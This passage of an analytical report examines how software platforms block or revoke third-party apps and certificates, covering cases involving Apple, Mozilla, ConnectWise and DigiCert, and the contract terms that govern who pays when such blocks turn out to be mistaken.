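The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reports that "many thousands" of users were affected. When they tried to open an app, macOS displayed a warning that the app would damage their computer and that they should move it to the Trash. Users who followed this advice might have deleted software they needed for work that day.

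Apple admitted the mistake and said that one of its automated security systems had flagged the certificate as bad. Apple doesn't seem to have explained publicly why. Monroe's apps were still available in the App Store at the time, which suggests that Apple hadn't found anything malicious in them.

Setapp distributed several of the apps, and its account, *What if your app stopped working?*, calls the episode the "Day Without Business". The name suggests that the worst of it lasted about a day. There is no public sign that Apple compensated Monroe or his customers.

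According to the blog post *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps*, nobody at Apple reviewed the system's decision, and Apple blocked all the developer's apps instead of only the files under suspicion. Apple also didn't tell users afterwards that the software was safe, so anyone who had believed the warning had no reason to change their mind.

Apple has said that notarization, its malware check on each version of an app, gives users a better experience than revoking a certificate. In principle, notarization lets Apple block one version without affecting the developer's other apps. According to the blog post, this probably would not have worked if the apps had contained real malware.

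The lack of review did more damage than the automation. Monroe could probably have answered Apple's questions that morning if anyone had asked him. Attacks as fast as the one on ConnectWise's backup app may call for automatic blocks, but some of those blocks will be wrong. A person needs to check every block within an hour or two, and the developer needs a way to reach that person.

Apple could also have given notice if it had no evidence of immediate harm. In June 2025 ConnectWise had to replace the certificates for three of its products after a researcher raised concerns about how one of them handled settings. Nobody had stolen the certificates. Its technology partners extended the deadline, and ConnectWise had four days from the evening it learned of the extension, according to its *Latest Advisories* (2026). Four days is too long if malware is spreading, but even a few hours would have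 given Apple time to call Monroe.

### Mozilla blocks Microsoft's add-on

In 2009 Microsoft used Windows Update to install two pieces of its own software in Firefox. One was the .NET Framework Assistant, which supported ClickOnce, a way to start Windows programs from a web page. The other was a plug-in for Windows Presentation Foundation, part of the same .NET software. Mozilla (2009) told users that most people with Windows had received them.

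That October, a serious vulnerability became known. According to Mozilla, Microsoft was recommending that all users disable the add-on, but some people had found it hard to remove. On 16 October Mozilla told Microsoft it wanted to disable both products for everyone. Microsoft agreed, and Mozilla immediately added them to its blocklist, which Firefox checks for add-ons to disable. Some users saw the change in less than an hour.

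Kerner (2009) estimates in *Mozilla Wrangles With Microsoft Firefox Add-ons* that "potentially tens of millions" of users saw a notice over the weekend that Firefox was blocking their Microsoft add-ons. According to a comment in Mozilla's public bug tracker, at least one of them followed the link for more information and found a page with nothing relevant.

The .NET Framework Assistant had nothing to do with the vulnerability. Another commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker called the add-on "collateral damage" and expected angry calls to company help desks if it was still unavailable on Monday. At 6:30 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 18 October, Mozilla announced that it had lifted the block after Microsoft confirmed that the add-on was not a route for the attack.

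The mistake therefore lasted about two days, mostly over a weekend. Softpedia's *Mozilla Ban of Microsoft Plug in Sparks Controversy* quotes Mike Shaver, Mozilla's vice president of engineering, apologising for the inconvenience. Mozilla isn't known to have offered compensation, and most users would have had little to claim for.

The plug-in is harder to classify. It exposed Firefox users to the vulnerability, but Microsoft had already released a patch, and users who had installed the patch were safe, according to a comment on SANS Internet Storm Center's *Disable MS09-054 patch, or Firefox Plugin?*. The block therefore protected users who hadn't installed the patch, but it also inconvenienced those who had.

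Someone asked Mozilla to unblock the plug-in for patched computers only. Mozilla instead began work on a way for users to override the block, and planned to lift it once enough people had the patch. On 19 October Shaver expected that to take about another 48 hours.

Unlike Apple, Mozilla spoke to the vendor first, but that didn't prevent the mistake. Microsoft agreed to block a harmless add-on even though it knew its own software far better than Mozilla did. It may not have finished investigating, or it may have preferred to disable too much while people were at risk. A vendor's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a block covers only the software it should. Talking to Microsoft still helped, because Mozilla had someone to ask over the weekend and could rely on the answer when it reversed the block.

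### ConnectWise disables eight ScreenConnect extensions

ScreenConnect is a ConnectWise product that IT firms use to control their clients' computers remotely. Other developers write extensions for it, so ConnectWise was the platform in this case. Less than a month earlier, ConnectWise had shut down its own backup app as a vendor.

On 11 November 2026 an intruder used ScreenConnect to install unauthorised remote-access software on at least 288 computers in 48 organisations. The intruder reached about a third of them within ten minutes and the rest within 90, according to Huntress's figures in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026). Huntress traced the intruder's commands to RMM+, an extension that lets other software manage ScreenConnect sessions.

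RMM+ bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and multifactor authentication, and relied on a shared access key. In two versions the key was blank by default, so if an administrator had never set one, the extension accepted a request with an empty key.

At 22:45 UTC that day, ConnectWise announced that it had disabled RMM+ and four related extensions in about 400 customer environments. It said repeatedly that having an extension installed didn't prove an intruder had got in. Comparing the 400 environments with Huntress's 48 organisations doesn't show how many blocks were unnecessary, because Huntress counted only organisations it monitored and one IT firm's environment can serve many organisations.

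Some of the 400 were probably not vulnerable to the blank-key attack. ConnectWise said that customers set a passphrase during setup, and ProVal Tech's *RMM+ Plugin Configuration*, a guide for administrators, tells them to create a random one. But ConnectWise had reason not to rely on customers having done so. Its investigation was only hours old, and Huntress suspected stolen passwords or hijacked sessions but still didn't know how the intruder had first got access, according to *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026).

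The block probably had very little effect on many customers. Huntress found that administrators had usually added RMM+ for one project and left it in place. Other customers were still using it, sometimes through another product. In *Installing the ScreenConnect Plugin into Labtech*, Cubert explains that a tool for repairing stalled monitoring software needed RMM+ for its ScreenConnect features. The tool's maker would have lost those features because of a flaw in someone else's extension.

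Greig reports that ConnectWise later traced the activity to RMM+ alone. The other four extensions were not necessarily false positives, because ConnectWise describes all five as one family, and their names suggest older versions or companion products. If they shared code with RMM+, they may have shared its flaw. ConnectWise still wanted all five disabled on 16 November, when it announced that its investigation was complete.

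On 13 November, ConnectWise removed three more extensions (ITBoost Integration, RepairShopr Integration and Guest Session Starter) from its marketplace and disabled them in customers' cloud environments "until further notice". It called this a precaution and gave no evidence of a flaw or misuse. Three days later, it named only the original five as extensions that had to stay disabled. It may have decided that the other three were safe, but it didn't say so, and a customer reading both notices couldn't tell whether to turn them back on.

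ConnectWise didn't name the makers of any of the eight extensions in its notices or say whether it contacted them before acting. Otto and Greig don't name the makers either, so it is unclear what happened to them. For a small developer, this silence could do more damage than the block, because customers know that ConnectWise considered the extension unsafe enough to disable and have no statement to the contrary.

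### Why the mistakes are hard to count

Monroe's apps and the .NET Framework Assistant were clear false positives because Apple and Mozilla admitted their mistakes. Most precautionary blocks are never so clearly shown to be right or wrong, because a block that prevented misuse looks the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing. For example, when HubSpot removed Gainsight's app, it may have stopped a thief who was about to try stolen tokens there, or no one may have been planning to try them.

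ConnectWise couldn't disable extensions for customers who ran ScreenConnect on their own servers, which allows a rare comparison with the customers whose extensions it did disable. Researchers kept reporting attacks on self-hosted customers who still had the RMM+ extensions enabled. According to Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, Huntress recorded a second wave on 13 November that affected 205 computers in 41 organisations. Splashtop sells a competing product, but ConnectWise also reported new attacks that day.

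This suggests that the block spared some cloud customers a further attack. The comparison is imperfect because the customers under attack had also failed to update ScreenConnect, while ConnectWise had updated its cloud servers itself. It also provides no evidence about the three extensions that ConnectWise disabled on 13 November.

An investigation after the block may not establish whether the app was misused. ConnectWise has no record of what happens inside its customers' environments once an intruder gets in, so it can't work out how many of the 400 were compromised. Gainsight's logs went back only a year, but the stolen tokens were older. In both cases, "no evidence of misuse" could mean that there was no misuse or that nobody kept the records that would show it.

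Counting the blocks that platforms later lifted doesn't help much to show how many were mistakes. Salesforce readmitted Gainsight's main product after a long list of repairs, which shows that the product had become safe, not that the block was a mistake. Other blocks lapse without an announcement, as Salesforce's notice about Klue did.

Suppose a platform blocks 20 apps in a year. Investigators clear three, confirm that five were misused, and never determine whether the other 12 were. The share blocked by mistake could be anywhere from 15%, if all 12 were misused, to 75%, if none were. If the platform reported only the three cleared apps as mistakes, it could seem much more accurate than it was.

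The known mistakes are also an unusual sample. Monroe's story reached the technology press, and Microsoft could speak directly to Mozilla's senior engineers. A vendor with 30 customers might lose half of them during a mistaken block without any news coverage.

Platforms could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a short record of each block, with its start and end dates, the kind of evidence behind it and what investigators found. Vendors might object to having a suspicion permanently on record, but customers usually hear about the block anyway, and a vendor that has been cleared would benefit from a public statement saying so.

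### Mozilla's current rules

Mozilla now publishes its rules for when to disable an add-on, in a document called *Add-ons Blocking Process*. Mozilla weighs the add-on's risk against its usefulness, the user's choice to install it, and the developer's freedom to distribute it. When the answer is unclear, Mozilla errs on the side of security.

Mozilla blocks an add-on if it has a critical security vulnerability, compromises users' privacy, severely undermines their consent or control, or appears to break the rules deliberately. It also blocks add-ons whose code it can't readily understand, and copies of add-ons it has already blocked. Mozilla can block only the versions that have a problem. In 2009, this would have spared users who had installed Microsoft's patch only if the patch had changed the plug-in's version number.

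Mozilla may contact the developer before blocking an add-on if it thinks the developer can fix the problem, and it expects a reply within three days. More often it gives no warning, because the violation seems deliberate or is too severe for Mozilla to wait. Developers can't ask Mozilla to block their own add-ons, but vendors can deactivate their own apps in Microsoft Entra.

Mozilla has two ways to disable an add-on. A block, or hard block, prevents users from turning it back on. A restriction, or soft block, lets them re-enable it if they accept the risk. Mozilla uses restrictions for less serious violations, partly to give developers time to fix them.

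Mozilla's 2024 requirements for the current version of soft blocks included preventing new installations of a restricted add-on version. Firefox would also move existing users with automatic updates switched on to a newer, approved version as soon as the developer released one.

Mozilla has become stricter about blocking add-ons. Under an older policy, soft blocks were "the preferred option in almost all cases", and Mozilla reserved hard blocks for malicious add-ons and for problems a soft block couldn't solve, such as a crash when Firefox starts. Mozilla later announced that it would block more proactively and cast "a wider net". Under the current rules, a critical vulnerability is enough for a hard block, even if the developer is honest and nobody has exploited it.

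Business platforms could use soft blocks when they suspect an app but have no sign of misuse. Salesforce could have disabled Salesloft's sales product everywhere and let administrators reconnect it after reading a warning. A company that had never used Drift might reasonably have accepted the risk to keep its sales records in sync. Soft blocks would also have suited the three extra ScreenConnect extensions.

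A soft block would have been a bad choice for ConnectWise's backup app in October, because each administrator who overrode it would have reopened a tenant to the thief. An administrator who overrides a block also puts at risk the staff and clients whose email is in the tenant, while a Firefox user who re-enables an add-on mostly risks their own data.

Mozilla's rules cover the decision to block an add-on in much more detail than the correction of a mistaken block. They give developers three days to respond, but set no deadline for Mozilla to review a block it has imposed. They also don't require Mozilla to announce that it blocked an add-on by mistake, or to compensate the developer. A platform that adopted these rules unchanged could still leave a developer in Monroe's position waiting for an answer.

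## A court halts a mass revocation: DigiCert and Alegeus, July 2024

Mozilla decides case by case when to block an add-on. Companies that issue certificates for websites have less freedom, because published rules require them to cancel a faulty certificate within a fixed time.

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate issuers, found a fault affecting more than 80,000 certificates and gave its customers less than a day to replace them. One customer, Alegeus, obtained a court order that stopped DigiCert from cancelling 72 of them. DigiCert then postponed the deadline for everyone and finished cancelling the certificates four days late.

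### The two deadlines

A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website, not an impostor's. A certificate authority, the company that issues the certificate, first checks that the customer controls the site's domain name. The site holds a private key, a secret it uses to prove that the certificate is its own. If the authority revokes the certificate, the site may stop working for visitors until its owner installs a new one.

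The revocation rules come from the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. They are binding only because browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks them, which would leave it with little to sell.

| Deadline | Reason for revoking a website's certificate |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The customer asks for it in writing |
| 24 hours | The customer says it never authorised the certificate |
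| 24 hours | Evidence that the private key has leaked |
| 24 hours | A proven way to work out the private key easily from the public one |
| 24 hours | Evidence that the check of domain control was unreliable |
| Five days | Misuse of the certificate, including use for a fraudulently misleading address |
| Five days | The customer breaks its agreement or loses the legal right to the domain |
| Five days | Information in the certificate is wrong or has materially changed |
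| Five days | The authority broke the rules in issuing it, or its own policy requires revocation |
| Five days | The key falls short of technical standards, or the method used to create it was flawed |
| Five days | The authority loses its right to issue certificates and hasn't arranged to keep its revocation records available |

Even for the five-day reasons, the authority should try to revoke the certificate within 24 hours. The five-day deadline dates from 2018. Before then, all 15 reasons in the rules required revocation within 24 hours, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018).

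An authority may consider how much harm a revocation would do, but only when choosing a date before the deadline. The rules also don't allow it to suspend a certificate, even while it investigates.

### A missing underscore

A customer can prove that it controls a domain by adding a record for it to DNS, the internet's address book, under a name that contains a random value from the certificate authority. That name must start with an underscore. After DigiCert began rebuilding its systems in 2019, one part of the systems left out the underscore. The fault affected 83,267 valid certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to *DigiCert*, an incident report by Rowley, the company's head of compliance.

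DigiCert publicly described the danger as an accidental match between a random value and a real address, which is almost impossible. A commenter on the incident report pointed out a more serious risk. Some services let anyone create an address under a shared domain, but reserve names that start with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user of such a service might have passed DigiCert's check and obtained a certificate for a domain that belonged to someone else. DigiCert's reports don't describe anyone doing this.

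Some of the certificates had nothing wrong with them. DigiCert hadn't recorded which random values included an underscore, so it decided to revoke every certificate that might be affected.

DigiCert reported the fault publicly at 02:17 UTC on 29 July and said it didn't expect any delay. It then took 20 hours to list the certificates and notify customers, and counted its 24-hour deadline from then. Several commenters argued that the 24 hours start when the certificate authority learns of the problem. By that count, DigiCert had already missed the deadline when Alegeus went to court.

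### What Alegeus argued

Alegeus runs a payment platform for health benefits that American employers offer their staff. On 30 July it sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until a judge can consider the matter properly.

Alegeus said it had to coordinate the replacement with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally required it to give them much more than 24 hours' notice. In *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Palmer asks why Alegeus signed such contracts when it knew about the 24-hour rule.

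The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides for a members' meeting, lists the four things a company must show to get such an order. The replies below come from the slides and from Palmer.

| What Alegeus had to show | Its argument | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| It would probably suffer irreparable harm | People would have trouble reaching their healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and lost goodwill | Alegeus had promised its clients more notice than the rules allow |
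| It would probably win its case | DigiCert had promised valid certificates and supplied improperly checked ones | Customers must accept that an authority can revoke when the rules require it |
| The balance of harm was in its favour | Waiting would cost DigiCert nothing, and the error was DigiCert's | DigiCert could lose the trust of browsers, though this was unlikely |
| The order would serve the public | Revocation would harm millions of people, and seven days' delay would not matter | The public also depends on prompt revocation |

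A reader's comment under Palmer's post made a better argument than any of these. The fault mattered because an impostor might have obtained a certificate, but Alegeus had confirmed that the 72 certificates were its own by suing to keep them. Leaving them in place for a few days therefore put almost nobody at risk. Palmer's broader concern was that a company that can't replace a certificate within hours will also be in trouble if someone steals its private key.

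### What the court ordered

The court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus asked for it, without hearing from DigiCert. The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates for Alegeus's websites for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

DigiCert's lawyers gave this account in the discussion under a second incident report, also titled *DigiCert*, by Rowley (2024). They said Alegeus had to show only a "reasonable fear" of harm, a lower standard than the four-part test. According to the report's timeline, DigiCert learned of the request at 11:33 UTC, more than seven hours before the order. But 11:33 in Utah is 17:33 UTC, which fits the lawyers' account much better, so the timeline probably mixes two time zones. DigiCert therefore had little chance to respond.

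The judge may not have seen the most important part of the contract. The main agreement between the two companies, which Alegeus filed with the court, had a clause saying it was the entire agreement and, according to Palmer, no relevant mention of revocation. DigiCert's separate terms of use let it revoke a certificate without notice when industry rules require it. DigiCert says the main agreement incorporates those terms, but Tim Callan of Sectigo, a DigiCert competitor, pointed out that Alegeus hadn't filed them.

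heise's *DigiCert*, a German news report, says the court considered the revocation a breach of contract. That goes too far, because the court had made only a temporary order after hearing one side.

### DigiCert postpones everything

Until that afternoon DigiCert had refused every request for more time. It was ready to revoke all the certificates, which would have taken about an hour and a half. But it had also spent much of the day talking with browser makers about the likely damage to hospitals, telephone networks and other critical services.

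The team that decides which certificate authorities Google's Chrome browser trusts told DigiCert that it couldn't grant exceptions. The team also said that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that it wouldn't punish the company for this delay alone.

At 19:52 UTC, DigiCert decided to delay the revocation, less than an hour after the court's order, according to its timeline. DigiCert (2024) told customers with "exceptional circumstances" that they could apply for an extension to 3 August at the latest. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in its alert *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that websites and services might be disrupted, and urged customers who couldn't meet the deadline to contact DigiCert.

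DigiCert received about 500 new requests for a delay and couldn't judge them in time. It had kept no record of the reasons customers gave earlier, because it had planned to refuse all delays. On 1 August it postponed revocation for everyone except customers who had finished replacing their certificates. It revoked the remaining certificates on 3 August. DigiCert later said that most customers probably hadn't qualified for a delay.

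It is unclear how much the court order influenced this decision. The order covered less than 0.1% of the certificates, and DigiCert blames the delay on customers who couldn't replace theirs in time. But DigiCert also said that making an exception for one customer had encouraged many others to ask for one. That customer may have been Alegeus. Even without the order, the problems at hospitals and telephone companies might have led to a delay.

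The delay protected some important services, but it also left thousands of certificates in use for customers who had no special need for it. DigiCert could have avoided much of this by identifying its most critical customers beforehand.

### How the dispute ended

DigiCert didn't contest the order. It helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on 1 August Alegeus's lawyers told the court that the companies had reached a preliminary agreement. On 2 August they jointly asked the court to lift the order, and it did so the next day. DigiCert announced that the companies had resolved the dispute. No public account describes a ruling on whether revocation would have breached the contract.

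Callan argued that DigiCert should have gone back to court immediately with the missing terms, and might then have revoked the certificates much sooner. That might have worked, but revoking them sooner would have made little difference to security if Alegeus's certificates were genuine. DigiCert got them replaced within days by cooperating, but other customers could see that going to court had worked.

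### The debate over delays

Palmer feared that customers would start using restraining orders routinely to avoid revocation. He suggested that browser makers might have to shorten the deadline until no customer could reach a court in time, or impose severe penalties for every delay. Another commenter said DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone.

These proposals would make court orders less of a threat, but they would also cut off hospitals and telephone networks without warning. That might be necessary if criminals were using stolen keys, but it would be a poor way to deal with an old checking error that nobody was known to have exploited.

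Callan wanted authorities to ban customers who sue to stop a revocation. DigiCert refused to punish customers for using their legal rights, and said courts wouldn't enforce a contract that took those rights away. Ben Wilson of Mozilla accepted that authorities must obey court orders. He drafted a rule that would make customers agree in advance to cooperate with revocation deadlines. Two suggestions in the Forum's slides were to require authorities to oppose such orders in court and to prepare an industry response for judges.

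Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team suggested that certificate authorities could avoid some revocations by checking control of a domain with several methods at once. If one method later proved faulty, the certificate could remain valid based on the others. DigiCert liked the idea, though it wouldn't help when someone steals a private key.

In 2025 DigiCert said that no customer could meet the standard of "exceptional circumstances", and told customers it would not delay revocation again. It can't guarantee this, because another court could still order it to wait.

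### Planning for mass revocation

Both deadlines were still in force as of August 2026, but authorities must now have a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates at once. The Forum's members voted for this requirement in July 2025, with twenty-nine authorities in favour, none against and one abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC-089*, 2025).

Since 1 December 2025 each authority has had to state publicly that it has such a plan, tests it every year and improves it. The plan must set measurable thresholds for when it takes effect, give staff specific roles, and explain how the authority will keep customers' contact details current and notify them. It must also set target times for revoking and replacing certificates. The authority can keep the plan private but must show it to auditors on request.

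Contact details matter because many of DigiCert's customers missed its warning in 2024. Some thought the email was a phishing attempt, and others said they never received it.

Mozilla already required a plan, and its *CA/Mass Revocation Events* provides a template. An earlier Mozilla proposal would have tested authorities by making them revoke a sample of customers' working certificates. In *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of the proposal, one participant objected that its customer contracts didn't provide for revocation as a test. The Forum's rule avoids this problem by excluding certificates in use from tests.

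The Forum is also shortening the maximum life of certificates, which fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029. This should push customers to automate replacement, which most of DigiCert's affected customers hadn't done. Automation wasn't always enough in 2024, because some customers' software had no way to detect that a certificate needed early replacement.

### Would fixed deadlines work for apps?

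A 24-hour deadline would have been too slow for the ConnectWise attack, where the main run of sign-ins ended within hours. But a rule requiring platforms to act within 24 hours of confirming misuse would have prevented GitHub's three-day wait in 2022. Such a rule would need a clearer definition of when the 24 hours begin than the certificate rules had.

Customers of a blocked app can also do less to restore service than DigiCert's customers could. Alegeus could get new certificates from DigiCert and install them with its clients' help. When Salesforce blocked Gainsight, customers couldn't repair Gainsight's systems or approve its return, however well they had prepared. A deadline for cutting off an app therefore doesn't limit how long the outage lasts. Platforms would need a separate deadline for reviewing the block.

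An app platform can block an app temporarily and restore it with the old grants intact, whereas a certificate authority can't reverse a revocation. The platform can therefore more easily justify blocking an app on incomplete evidence, provided it reviews the block quickly.

A last-minute court order is also less likely to stop a platform. Alegeus had time to sue because DigiCert announced the revocation in advance, while Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens before customers knew about the problem. A customer could still ask a court to make a platform restore an app, but if an intruder was copying other customers' data, the harm to them would weigh against the request.

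If a customer did get a court order before the cut-off, the risk to other customers would depend on whether they shared a credential. Salesforce could leave one customer's refresh token active and revoke the rest, just as DigiCert could have left Alegeus's 72 certificates valid. But ConnectWise's stolen credential covered every tenant, so an order to keep it working for one customer's backups would have left the thief with access to every tenant.

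Platforms could adopt the planning requirement even without a fixed deadline. Salesforce could keep a current security contact for each customer and rehearse a cut-off each year with the makers of its most widely used apps. It could also ask customers in advance which apps they can't work without, so that during an attack it wouldn't have to sort through hundreds of urgent requests, as DigiCert did.

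## What the contracts allow, and who pays

DigiCert's main agreement with Alegeus contained no relevant terms on revocation, which gave Alegeus room to argue. A vendor that Salesforce or Google cuts off has much less room, because both companies reserve the right to disable an outside app based on their own judgement of the risk. They set no limit on how long the block lasts, and they exclude nearly all compensation if the app turns out to be safe.

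### Salesforce's terms with vendors

Salesforce's terms for companies that connect apps to its services, dated 20 July (Salesforce, 2026), let it suspend an app that, in its judgment, "threatens the security, integrity or availability" of those services. Potential access to customers' data is enough for a suspension, so Salesforce doesn't have to show that anyone misused the app. It also doesn't have to give notice, limit the block to affected customers or review it by a particular date.

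Salesforce can also suspend an app "for convenience", meaning for any reason. Vendors in its partner programme that follow its rules get 30 days' notice, and those with a distribution agreement are exempt from such suspensions. Neither protection applies when Salesforce suspends an app as a security threat.

Salesforce's (2026) terms for vendors that sell through its marketplace's payment system, dated 25 March, seem more lenient than the July terms, but they cover only the vendor's use of the sales system. They let Salesforce act immediately on a security threat only if it is imminent. Salesforce may also act immediately if the vendor seriously breaches the terms, breaks the law or violates someone's rights. In each case, it must first make reasonable efforts to give the vendor notice and a chance to fix the problem. Salesforce could give a vendor time to respond under the March terms and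 still disconnect its app at once under the July terms.

Under the July terms, Salesforce is not liable to the vendor or a customer for a suspension, "including for a refund of fees". If the law doesn't allow that exclusion, Salesforce's liability is limited to $1,000. The March 2024 partner agreement (Salesforce, 2024), which Salesforce may since have replaced, instead caps liability at the programme fees the vendor paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and business interruption. The partner agreement prevails if the two conflict on liability, so a vendor in the programme could probably claim up to its higher cap.

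Salesforce acknowledges in the July terms that a suspension can cause data loss or downtime for customers. It makes the vendor responsible for warning them of this risk, although only Salesforce decides when to suspend an app.

### Salesforce's terms with customers

Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), its standard customer contract dated 1 June, lets Salesforce withdraw the connection to an outside app if the app no longer works with Salesforce "in a manner acceptable to SFDC" (Salesforce). Customers get no refund, credit or other compensation, and their subscription fees stay the same.

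The agreement also has a procedure for removing an app that breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates Salesforce's acceptable use policy. The customer normally gets notice and a chance to remove the app first. This procedure doesn't fit an honest vendor whose tokens someone has stolen, so for an emergency block Salesforce probably relies on its terms with the vendor, which don't require any notice to the customer.

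For other claims, Salesforce limits its liability to the fees the customer paid for the service involved in the previous 12 months. That cap is far higher than $1,000, but the agreement excludes lost revenue and business interruption, which make up most of an outage's cost.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's agreement with developers in its Workspace Marketplace took effect on 14 August 2025, two weeks before Google cut off Drift Email. The agreement lets Google "remotely disable or remove" an app that it considers an undue risk to users' data (Google, 2025). Google doesn't have to warn the developer, and it accepts no liability for damages.

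If Google removes an app because it is defective or malicious, the developer must pay Google what buyers spent on the app during the previous year. The agreement doesn't require Google to pass that money on to customers, or to return it if the app proves safe. A cleared developer could argue that its app was never defective, but Google may withhold the amount from the developer's future sales in the meantime.

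Google gives its own customers better terms. Its general terms of 13 October 2025, which cover Workspace, let it suspend a customer's use immediately to protect its services or other customers (Google, 2025). But Google must lift the suspension once the cause is resolved, and must normally explain the reason if the customer asks.

A customer might argue that disabling an outside app suspends part of its use of Workspace, but that would be a difficult argument to make because Google treats outside products as a matter between the customer and the vendor. Google could easily make the same two promises to developers. If Salesforce had made them to Salesloft, it would have had to explain why Drift stayed blocked after Mandiant verified the repairs.

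ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that Google has since widened the grounds in its customer terms for suspending customers it considers a financial or behavioural risk. The September update seems to concern customers' conduct, not compromised apps.

Service credits are unlikely to help either. Google's service-level agreement for Workspace, last modified on 31 August 2026, caps them at the value of 15 days of service. The credits compensate for failures of Google's own services, so a customer whose email still works would have little basis for claiming one over a disabled app.

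Microsoft's agreement with companies that sell through its marketplace allows it to remove or suspend a listing if the seller breaches the agreement (Microsoft, 2021). Removing a listing doesn't disconnect existing customers. Like Microsoft's switch for disabling apps in Entra, this provision is better suited to a vendor that has misbehaved than to one that is a victim of theft.

| Contract | When the platform may act | Notice required first? | Limit on length | Most the platform pays |
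|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce with vendors, July 2026 | It judges an app to be a security threat | No | None | Nothing or $1,000; perhaps a year's programme fees for partners |
| Salesforce with customers, June 2026 | An outside app no longer works acceptably with its services | No | None | Nothing for the lost connection; a year's fees for other claims |
| Google with developers, August 2025 | It considers an app an undue risk to users' data | No | None | Nothing |
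| Google with customers, October 2025 | It needs to suspend the customer's use to protect its services or others | No | Until the cause is resolved | A year's fees |

### A 20-day block of an innocent vendor

Suppose a company pays Salesforce $120,000 a year. It also pays a vendor $36,500 a year, or $100 a day, for an app that helps its staff manage renewals. Salesforce disables the app for 20 days, about as long as Gainsight's main product was disconnected. Investigators then find that nobody had broken into the vendor.

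This example uses real contract terms with invented figures. The vendor has 500 customers like this one and paid Salesforce $20,000 in programme fees the previous year. It credits every customer for the 20 days, but 5% leave anyway.

| Who loses | What | Amount | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fees for an app it couldn't use | $2,000 | $2,000 from the vendor |
| Customer | Staff time on workarounds and reconnection | $8,000 | Probably nothing |
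| Customer | One lost renewal | $30,000 | Nothing |
| Vendor | Credits to 500 customers | $1,000,000 | Probably nothing; at most $20,000 from Salesforce |
| Vendor | A year's fees from 25 customers who leave | $912,500 | Nothing |

The customer would probably seek compensation from Salesforce first. It paid Salesforce about $6,600 for those 20 days, but Salesforce itself kept working, and the agreement rules out compensation for the lost connection. The agreement also excludes lost revenue, which covers the lost renewal, and business interruption, which probably covers the staff time. Threatening to leave wouldn't help much, because the customer must give Salesforce 30 days to correct a serious breach, and the block ends after 20 days.

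The customer would next turn to the vendor, which in this example gives a full credit. Another vendor's contract might exclude outages that a platform causes. Some vendors also pass the platform's terms on to their own customers. Certinia, which builds business software on Salesforce, includes Salesforce's terms of use in its contract. If part of the app kept working, as Salesloft's sales product did, the vendor might offer only a partial credit. Even with the full credit, the customer recovers only 5% of its $40,000 loss.

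The vendor's only possible claim is against Salesforce, and it could recover at most $20,000, about 1% of its loss. It would first have to prove that Salesforce broke the contract. The investigators' findings wouldn't prove that, because the contract lets Salesforce switch off an app it judges to be a threat, even if that judgment turns out to be wrong.

California law governs the July terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a company from excluding liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. That rule would apply to a block that Salesforce knew to be baseless, but not to one it imposed by honest mistake.

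The vendor must defend Salesforce against other people's claims arising from its app, unless Salesforce's own breach caused them. If the customer sued Salesforce over the outage, Salesforce could therefore ask the vendor to cover its legal costs. The vendor would have a good argument that the outage arose from Salesforce's decision and not from the app, but it might have to make that argument in court.

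The repayment clause in Google's agreement could cost the vendor much more than the outage itself. If Google treated the app as defective, the vendor might have to repay up to $36,500 for each customer who had bought it in the past year, about 18 times the value of the 20 lost days.

The customer's or vendor's insurance might cover some of these losses. That depends on whether the policy covers outages that a supplier causes deliberately as a precaution, or only those caused by attacks and technical failures. It also depends on how long an outage must last before cover begins.

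For most vendors, getting the app restored matters far more than damages. Terms.Law's *App store policy takedown of a B2B SaaS plugin*, a lawyer's anonymised account, describes a small developer with a few hundred paying business customers. An app store decided that the developer's plugin asked for too many permissions and removed the plugin as soon as the store sent notice, so customers lost access overnight. A developer of that size may run out of money long before it could win a lawsuit.

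### If the platform acts too late

A platform that waits to switch off an app may face claims over stolen data. Salesforce disclaims responsibility when an outside app or its provider discloses, changes or deletes a customer's data. But a thief with stolen tokens is arguably neither the app nor its provider. Salesforce also promises customers safeguards designed to prevent unauthorised access, so a customer could argue that Salesforce should have noticed the thief.

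Salesforce would reply that the customer chose the app. Its *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) guarantees nothing about the security of partners' apps, even those Salesforce has reviewed, and makes customers responsible for evaluating them. Few customers could evaluate an app properly, and none could have inspected Gainsight's systems and discovered that tokens from 2017 still worked.

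To win damages for delay, a customer would normally have to show that an earlier cut-off would have prevented its loss. A customer would find that hard to show about Salesforce's delay in blocking Drift, because the last known theft had already happened. A better claim would be that Salesforce should have spotted the thefts while they were going on.

The Gainsight case looks more awkward for Salesforce because the intruder tested the stolen tokens in bulk four weeks before Salesforce revoked them, and may have begun copying data soon after the tests. A customer would still need evidence that a reasonably careful platform would have noticed the tests.

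GitHub's three-day delay in 2022 is the clearest case, because GitHub already knew about the theft. But a customer would need GitHub's logs to show that the intruder copied anything during those days.

Unlike the business that stored their data, the people whose records a thief copies never agreed to Salesforce's contract, so its liability cap doesn't bind them. But they would have to persuade a court that Salesforce owed them a duty to protect their data, and that its failure to do so harmed them.

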